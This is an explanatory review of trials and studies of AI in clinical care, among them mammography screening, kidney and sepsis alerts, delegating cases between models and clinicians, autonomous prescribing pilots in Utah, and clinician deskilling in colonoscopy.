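The largest trial is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to mammography screening with or without a model between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial model called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The radiologists also used the model's output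 to help them find cancers. A person read every mammogram, so the trial had no model-alone arm.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. The first row of the table comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that also reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

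| | With the model | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to check that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%, and the result met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial does not establish that they fell.

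The rise in sensitivity is better supported, but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Radiologists with the model found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. That screening would have found some of them at a later stage, and others might never have done any harm.

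The position paper argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers early is good, but their size alone cannot show which would have stayed harmless. The next round of screening should find fewer cancers in the model group if the first round simply found them sooner. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

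A better model may not prevent many more interval cancers. In a separate study of old mammograms, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 45.0% of the interval cancers, and a newer version gave it to 44.5%. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share given the top score rose from 87.1% with the MASAI version to 93.5% with the newer one.

Taib and colleagues found that readers miss more cancers when the model misses them too. This may have happened in MASAI as well, but if so, the gains outweighed the losses. Screening also makes it easier for a good prediction to improve the outcome, because reading the image is the radiologist's only task at that moment, a biopsy can show whether a suspicious finding is cancer, and breast cancer has effective treatments.

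### A kidney alert that was right and did not help

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors often overlook because it causes no symptoms. The alert used a simple rule that applied when creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the previous week. By this definition, only 11 of the 6,030 patients in the trial turned out not to have the condition, because of laboratory errors.

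The computer randomly assigned each patient to the alert or to usual care. The alert popped up whenever a clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record, and it linked to a set of tests. For the typical patient, it reached seven different clinicians. Clinicians responded, but only slightly. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with the alert and 34.8% without it, and recorded the kidney injury for 70.0% with the alert and 63.0% without it. They asked kidney specialists for advice equally often in both groups.

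Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of patients without it. Clinicians saw the alert and made small changes to care in response, but these did not help. Wilson and colleagues note that kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so doctors cannot tell from an alert alone what to do.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients with the alert died (15.6%), compared with 33 without it (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with the alert, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

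The higher mortality is hard to dismiss. Before the alert went live at either of the two hospitals, the researchers had already planned to compare hospitals, and the death rate without the alert matched the rate there two years earlier. But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and 92 deaths is a small number. They also could not find a cause, since extra fluids, other drugs and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. They suggest that the alert may have distracted clinicians from more important work or led them to do something unnecessary. The ethics boards had allowed the trial without patients' consent because an informational alert seemed almost free of risk.

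An alert that names an action may do better. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) tested one in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. Zoler reports in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that clinicians stopped the drugs more often and that outcomes improved in a subgroup of the more than 5,000 patients. A subgroup result is weak evidence of benefit, just as a result from two hospitals is weak evidence of harm.

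Results in this field have depended heavily on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three earlier randomised trials had less favourable results, some of which pointed to harm. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies of 41,837 patients and found less worsening of kidney injury with alerts but no reduction in deaths.

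### Sepsis alerts

Many of the encouraging results on sepsis alerts also come from non-randomised studies. The best-known study covers TREWS, a machine-learning system that monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. Physician's Weekly reports that 6,877 of them had sepsis that the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After statistical adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

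Every patient had an alert, so this comparison is between fast and slow responses to it. A ward that is too busy to confirm an alert may also be slow with everything else, and patients with unusual symptoms may be harder to treat and their alerts harder to confirm. Nobody assigned patients to the TREWS alert at random, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* says a trial of it "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

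The TREWS data are better evidence about how clinicians respond to alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. At one health system that used Epic's sepsis model, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023, which left the model little chance of helping patients.

Comparisons over time have a different weakness: outcomes may already have been improving. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used records of 718,000 patients in three English hospital groups from 2010 to 2020. Deaths fell in every group after it introduced a sepsis screening tool, but they were already falling, and after adjustment for this trend the drop was significant in only two groups. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts,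 but any biases in those studies carry over to the pooled result.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, only three of which tested what happened when clinicians used the alerts. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it.

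*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes SCREEN, a larger trial of a much simpler rule, in 45 hospital wards. All wards began without the alert, and every two months the researchers switched it on in five more, in random order. The alert used qSOFA, a three-point score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and both a nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it. In 2024, Arabi and colleagues reported that the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alert, after adjustment. The trial took place during the Covid-19 pandemic and every ward went from having no alert to having one, so the result depends on how well the adjustment accounted for other changes over time.

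If the benefit is real, a likely reason is that doctors who learn of sepsis early can give antibiotics, whereas doctors who learn of kidney injury early often have no comparable treatment. That would explain how a crude sepsis score could save lives even though a nearly perfect rule for detecting kidney injury did not.

### Prompting a conversation

Predictions can also prompt doctors to talk to patients. Many people with cancer die without discussing their wishes for treatment near the end of life. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) used a machine-learning model to find patients with at least a 10% risk of dying within 180 days. In the trial, nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania switched to the new system in random order.

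Each week, clinicians received an email showing how their number of conversations compared with their colleagues' and listing up to six high-risk patients with appointments the following week. On the morning of each appointment, they got a text message about the patient unless they had opted out. Before the switch, the model made predictions but clinicians weren't shown them, and they received only a simpler weekly email about their own performance.

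Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, give the results after 40 weeks.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation recorded, high-risk visits | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversation recorded, other visits | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
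| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospice care before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Clinicians clearly acted on the prompts, although they still recorded no conversation at more than 86% of high-risk visits. Late use of cancer drugs fell significantly, but the other three measures of care near death did not change. The size of the fall is uncertain, because the raw figures correspond to a reduction in the odds of about 30%, while the adjusted estimate is 75%. Among the patients the model had flagged, the fall was not quite statistically significant, so the predictions may not have caused the overall fall.

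The trial cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text messages. Messages about patients the oncologists picked themselves might also have worked, though Zachariah and colleagues' results suggest that oncologists would have picked less accurately than the model. The researchers also didn't ask patients whether the conversations helped them.

### A language model in Nairobi clinics

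Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit, but the clinician makes every decision. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red alert opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

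*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians in each clinic got the tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 6 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7 fewer per 100 visits).

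The raters saw only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings without improving the care as much. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not significant and only about 39% of patients responded. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

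The study is most informative about whether clinicians act on advice. At first, 35–40% of visits in the tool group ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the other group, where the computer recorded alerts without displaying them. Penda then sped up the tool, coached clinicians and told each one how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the tool group and stayed at 40% in the other. In the first month, before most of this effort, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% and could have been due to chance.

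Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a randomised trial in the same network, with patients' health as its main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* enrolled 9,691 patients under the care of 103 clinical officers. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

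Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. But clinicians prescribed antibiotics to patients with a fever about as often whether or not they had the tool.

The problem seems to have been that clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice. Experts considered 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4%. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used it a few weeks earlier and learned from it, which would have made the groups more alike.

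Outcomes also had little room to improve, because 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* quotes a clinician who credits the tool with catching a child's illness that she would otherwise have missed. Such cases could be real but too rare for a trial of this size to detect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions.

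### Certified software that saved only time

Regulatory approval does not guarantee that a tool makes doctors more accurate. Prof. Valmed, a language model for medical use, has been on sale in the European Union since it was certified in March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a trial of the software by Kremer, Knitza and colleagues with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway. The trial used three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases, not real patients. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with the software and 35.0% with their usual resources. The software saved time, reducing the average from 206 seconds per case to 94.

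Both groups first answered without any help. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports their starting accuracy as 22.2% and 23.3%, so the software helped about as much as an ordinary search did. The model alone got 33.3% right, so clinicians had no better answer to adopt. Yet the average confidence of physicians with the software rose from 39% to 57%. The trial used only three cases, so it is weak evidence of how the software would do on other diseases.

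### The missing arm

None of the trials with patients included a group treated on the model's output alone, so they cannot show whether the clinician improves on the model.

In the kidney, cancer and Nairobi studies, the computer also recorded what the model would have displayed for patients in the comparison group. If that output amounts to a recommendation to treat or not, researchers could use Ben-Michael and colleagues' method to estimate a range for how well the model alone would have done. This would not work for a message that a patient's kidneys are failing, because such a message doesn't recommend whether to treat.

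## Which cases should the model decide, and which the clinician?

Under delegation, a hospital lets the model decide some cases and sends the rest to clinicians. In tests on stored breast and chest images, a good split was often more accurate than leaving every case to the model or every case to clinicians. Few health services yet let a model act on its share without a person checking, and some doctors and investors now argue that the checking does harm.

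### The delegation problem

Suppose a hospital has the model's output for a patient and must choose between the model alone, the clinician alone and the clinician with the output. Agarwal and colleagues choose the option $\tau$ with the lowest value of

$$m\,V_\tau(s) + C_\tau$$

where $s$ is the model's output and $V_\tau(s)$ is the average harm from errors among patients with that output, measured in missed cases. The cost of a missed case in dollars is $m$, and $C_\tau$ is the cost of the clinician's time, which is zero when the model decides alone.

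In an invented example, a missed pneumonia costs $500, an unnecessary treatment costs $250 and a clinician's reading costs $10. The model is well calibrated, and when it decides alone, everyone with a risk above one third gets treatment. The table shows the average total cost per patient for three model outputs.

| Model's output | Model alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
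| 3% | **$15** | $30 | $27.50 |
| 40% | $150 | **$100** | $115 |
| 70% | $75 | $80 | **$65** |

At 40%, the model alone would treat every patient, and the 60% who don't need treatment would make the average cost 0.6 × $250 = $150 per patient. The clinician's errors cost $90, so the reading is well worth $10. Seeing an output this uncertain makes this clinician slightly worse, so the hospital should not show it. At 70%, the output improves the clinician's decisions enough to justify both the reading and the display. At 3%, the clinician's errors cost more than the model's, so the model should decide no matter how expensive a missed case is. If a missed case cost only $50, the model should decide all three cases, because a clinician could not prevent enough harm to cover the $10.

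### The best split for 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues solved this problem with the results of their X-ray experiment, concentrating on airspace opacity, the pale patches in the lungs. They set the cost of a reading at $10, roughly what they paid per patient. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false positive is half as bad as a miss. Nobody knows what a missed case costs in dollars, so they repeated the calculation for a wide range of values.

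If a missed case costs less than about $100, the model should decide almost everything. When a missed case is expensive enough, people should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the model's prediction. The most accurate split reduced the harm from errors and saved $4.90 of the $10 reading cost per patient, compared with having a radiologist read every image alone.

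Because of how the radiologists used the model's assistance, it was rarely the best option. It misled them when the model was uncertain. It helped them most when the predicted probability was very low, but in those cases the model alone was more accurate than the radiologists with assistance.

If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, there would be no reason to hide the model's output from them, since readings took about as long with it as without it. The model would decide some cases, and a radiologist who saw its output would decide the others. Even if a missed case cost $10,000, the model would decide 21% of cases, because the radiologist would reach the same decision in those cases. The advice to hide predictions from radiologists therefore depends on the mistakes they currently make, and it would change if training corrected those mistakes.

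The analysis has other limits. It treats one finding at a time, although a radiologist who opens an image to check for one problem can also look for others. It assumes that radiologists would read images the same way if they knew the model had already taken the easy cases. Few patients had outputs above 80%, so the results are weak in that range. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that the conclusion may not hold for generative AI.

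### Training a model to defer

A delegation rule requires knowing which cases clinicians judge more accurately than the model. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that use examples to teach the model to recognize these cases. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model on past cases, each with the patient's data, the correct diagnosis and an expert's decision. The trained model can give a diagnosis or answer "defer", which passes the case to the expert.

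Ideally, the model should defer when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \le P(\text{expert is right} \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the data the model has and $y$ stands for each possible diagnosis. If the likeliest diagnosis has a probability of 85% and experts are right about 90% of similar cases, the expert should decide. If experts are right about 80%, the model should.

To learn this rule, the model divides a total of 100% between the possible diagnoses and "defer". For each training case, the penalty is

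$$-\log q_{\text{correct}} - \mathbb{1}[\text{expert right}]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

where $q_{\text{correct}}$ is the share given to the correct diagnosis, $q_{\text{defer}}$ is the share given to "defer", and the second term counts only if the expert was right. Reducing the penalty raises the share for "defer" on the kinds of case that experts get right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, "defer" gets the largest share when the rule above favours the expert.

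A simpler method is to train an ordinary model, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare it with the model's. Mozannar and Sontag object that such a model uses part of its limited capacity on cases the expert will handle anyway. They tested both methods on photographs of animals and vehicles, with a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, their method got 70% of the photographs right and the simpler one got 62%.

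Most of the experts in these experiments were simulated, including those in a test on chest X-rays. Deciding which cases to leave to real experts is harder, because they often have information the model lacks. For example, a radiologist may need the patient's chart to interpret a pale patch, and the model would have to predict from the image alone which patients' charts would explain it.

Splitting cases between a model and a person can be less fair than leaving them all to either one. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared the false-alarm rate for tweets in African-American English with the rate for other tweets. The rates differed by 3 percentage points for a simulated expert and 23 for the model, but by 45 when the simpler method divided the tweets between them. A hospital would therefore need to check error rates in each patient group for the whole system,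 not just for the model and the clinicians separately.

Newer methods also choose what the expert sees. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to pick both the expert and the information that expert receives, given the cost of each. Agarwal and colleagues face a similar choice when they decide whether to show a radiologist the prediction.

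### Deferral without retraining the model

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial model, because the manufacturer or a regulator has fixed its design. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system developed at Google that works with such models. CoDoC learns from past cases, using the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed result, such as a biopsy. It estimates whether the model or the clinician does better at each score, and smooths these estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine which one it chooses. For a new patient, it either accepts the model's answer or sends the case to clinicians, who work without AI.

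The researchers tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women. In Britain two readers assess each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares this standard with the model and with two settings of CoDoC.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
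| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The setting that reduces false alarms has the clearer advantage. It would spare about 8 women in 1,000 a false alarm, find about as many cancers as two readers do, and cut the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. About 16 in 1,000 women in this group had cancer, so the other setting would find roughly one more cancer for every 2,000 women, but also raise about 20 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity "non-inferior" to that of two readers, but they allowed a drop of up to 5 percentage points, which is a lot in screening.

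CoDoC does not always help. In a test with five commercial models that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Bangladesh, it reduced false alarms for three but did not improve the two most accurate. To check whether a better rule could have improved those two, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test answers, and it still gained almost nothing. Both models were so much better than the radiologists that the researchers could not use the models' scores to find a useful group of cases to hand over.

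CoDoC uses only the model's score, so it always sends two patients with the same score to the same decision-maker, whether that is the model or the clinician. If the model gives an unusual patient a confident but wrong score, CoDoC will probably leave the case to the model. The tests used clinicians' past opinions, so they cannot show how radiologists would perform if they received only the difficult cases. A radiologist looking for tuberculosis may also notice another lung disease, which a tuberculosis model deciding alone would miss.

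### Triage and a safety net in Germany

The German study PRAIM tried a similar division of work in ordinary breast screening. It built on a study of stored mammograms by Leibig and colleagues (2022), *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. On its own, the model had lower sensitivity and specificity than a radiologist. When it decided only the cases it was confident about, it could classify 63% of all cases as normal without a radiologist, and sensitivity and specificity were both higher than for a radiologist alone.

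*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal, left most of the others untagged, and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. For these, the radiologist first read the images without help. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious, an alert marked the area of concern and prompted a second look.

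Two radiologists read each mammogram, with or without the software. After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used it and 5.7 when neither did. About as many women had to return for further tests with the software (37.4 per 1,000) as without it (38.3). The software's safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

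Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each mammogram, so the comparison was not randomised. They could see the "normal" tags before choosing, and some read the tagged mammograms with the software and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the adjustment. A check with a made-up intervention showed no sign of remaining bias, but it was too imprecise to rule out a moderate amount.

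Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the smaller rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The study had no results yet on cancers that appear between screenings. Several of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

In PRAIM, radiologists still read every mammogram, but the researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read those the software tagged normal. Compared with ordinary screening, the number of readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls for further tests by 15%, while cancer detection would still have been 17% higher. Few cancers would have been lost, since radiologists found only 20 among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the software group, or about one in 7,700. That count leaves out any cancers that both the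 radiologists and the software missed, which will be found only in later follow-up.

### Models that already act alone

Screening for diabetic eye disease is the best-established example of a model deciding alone. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which uses photographs of the retina to decide whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist. A primary care clinic can act on the result without a specialist reading the photographs. In the trial behind the authorisation, the software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. The task suits a model acting alone because it involves one narrow question and a false alarm leads only to an eye examination.

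In England, some hospitals use DERM, software that assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions. If a patient urgently referred for suspected skin cancer has a lesion that appears harmless, DERM can discharge them without a dermatologist's review. In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service, recommended its use for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. A wrong discharge can be much more serious than an unnecessary referral, because the patient leaves believing that nothing is wrong.

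Utah's prescription programme has attracted more attention, but it is less autonomous than many headlines suggest. Doctronic's AI checks a patient's previous prescriptions, asks about side effects and changes in health, and recommends whether to renew a drug. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the original terms, which covered 190 common drugs. Physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the AI would handle later ones alone. Even if none of those 250 contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%.

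Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah waived its own legal requirements and that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene. In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the programme to be suspended. Utah kept it but removed two drugs. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

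TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the first five months of the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. So in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a drug when a physician wanted to check something first. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of them. The physicians' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they relied on information the AI had gathered and may have been influenced by its recommendation.

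A newer programme goes further and has, since 5 October 2026, let Nolla Health's AI start acne treatment with one of eight creams or gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician has to check each prescription before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 400, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions every week. After that, the physician checks only a monthly sample of at least 10%. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a similar plan for another company, August AI, to refill drugs for stable adults.

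Monthly checks could detect a common problem, but they would often come too late for a patient with a rare and serious one. That risk is easier to accept for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness and dry skin, than for a heart drug.

### Does the physician's check make care worse?

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians who use AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports their claim that language models already do better than physicians at taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. They argue that once a model is consistently better, a physician who can overrule it will reject too many of its right answers. They cite Vaccaro and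 colleagues' finding that people usually lower the performance of a model that is better than they are, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found no advantage for physicians with AI over AI alone.

Some of the differences they cite are large. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In one trial, diabetes patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some areas of medicine by 2030. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

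Clinicians may still need to decide some cases even when the model is more accurate on average. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, CheXpert was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet accuracy was highest when about half the cases went to people. The tuberculosis results are mixed, since radiologists could improve on three of the models but not on the two best. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and his co-authors themselves make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians there.

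Physicians also reply that they can examine the patient and notice things nobody has written down. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when renewing a prescription. A clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. An AI can ask about a rash, as Doctronic's asks about side effects, but it depends on the patient to notice and describe it. This objection is strongest where bedside information matters most, as in the sepsis study in which emergency physicians outperformed a machine-learning model, and much weaker where a decision depends only on an image or a lab value.

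Rare but serious errors are another reason to have physicians review a model's decisions. Suppose a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A physician who reviews them all corrects 15 of these errors but changes 25 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94%. If two of the corrected errors would each have killed a patient and the 25 new ones cause only short delays, the review is still worthwhile. Studies that only count right answers can't show whether review has this benefit, because a physician may instead overlook the dangerous errors and correct the trivial ones.

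Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. Real patients, however, may leave out important facts or misunderstand a question. Some comparisons were also unfair to physicians. In one, Microsoft's system made the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. But the models in these studies are already out of date, and newer ones would probably do better on the same cases.

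Some patients will want a person to decide even if the model is more accurate, particularly when the choice depends on what they value, such as whether to accept a risky operation for a chance of a longer life. Others will prefer the model because it is cheaper or quicker. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, plus about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicines, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Without the model, people who can't afford the visit may go untreated.

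## What does long use do to clinicians' skills and to the model's accuracy?

Most experiments on model assistance last a few hours, but a hospital may use a model for years. In that time, clinicians may get worse at working without it, or never learn to. The model's predictions also change how doctors treat patients, and so change the records that hospitals use to check the model. These records can make a model look inaccurate when it saves lives and accurate when it leads to deaths.

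### Detecting growths in the bowel

The main evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

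| | Colonoscopies | Doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The software may not have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many procedures in the second period, so the patients may have been different and the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could happen if those high rates were partly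 luck.

Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas less often than before its introduction, though the difference could be due to chance. They may have started searching less carefully every day, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

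| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. When it was removed, their detection was about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a change between a fall of about 5 points and a rise of about 2, so it doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. The software hadn't helped these doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it.

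The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the software. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after the software was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it a reassuring signal. But doctors also improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the software.

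The evidence outside colonoscopy is thinner still. *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one medical study, the Polish one.

### A skill lost or never learned

A trainee who always works with a model may never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor can lose. Suppose a trainee's unaided detection rate rises from 15% to 22% over two years of working with the model, but would have reached 28% with practice without it. A before-and-after comparison would show the 7-point gain but not the 6-point shortfall.

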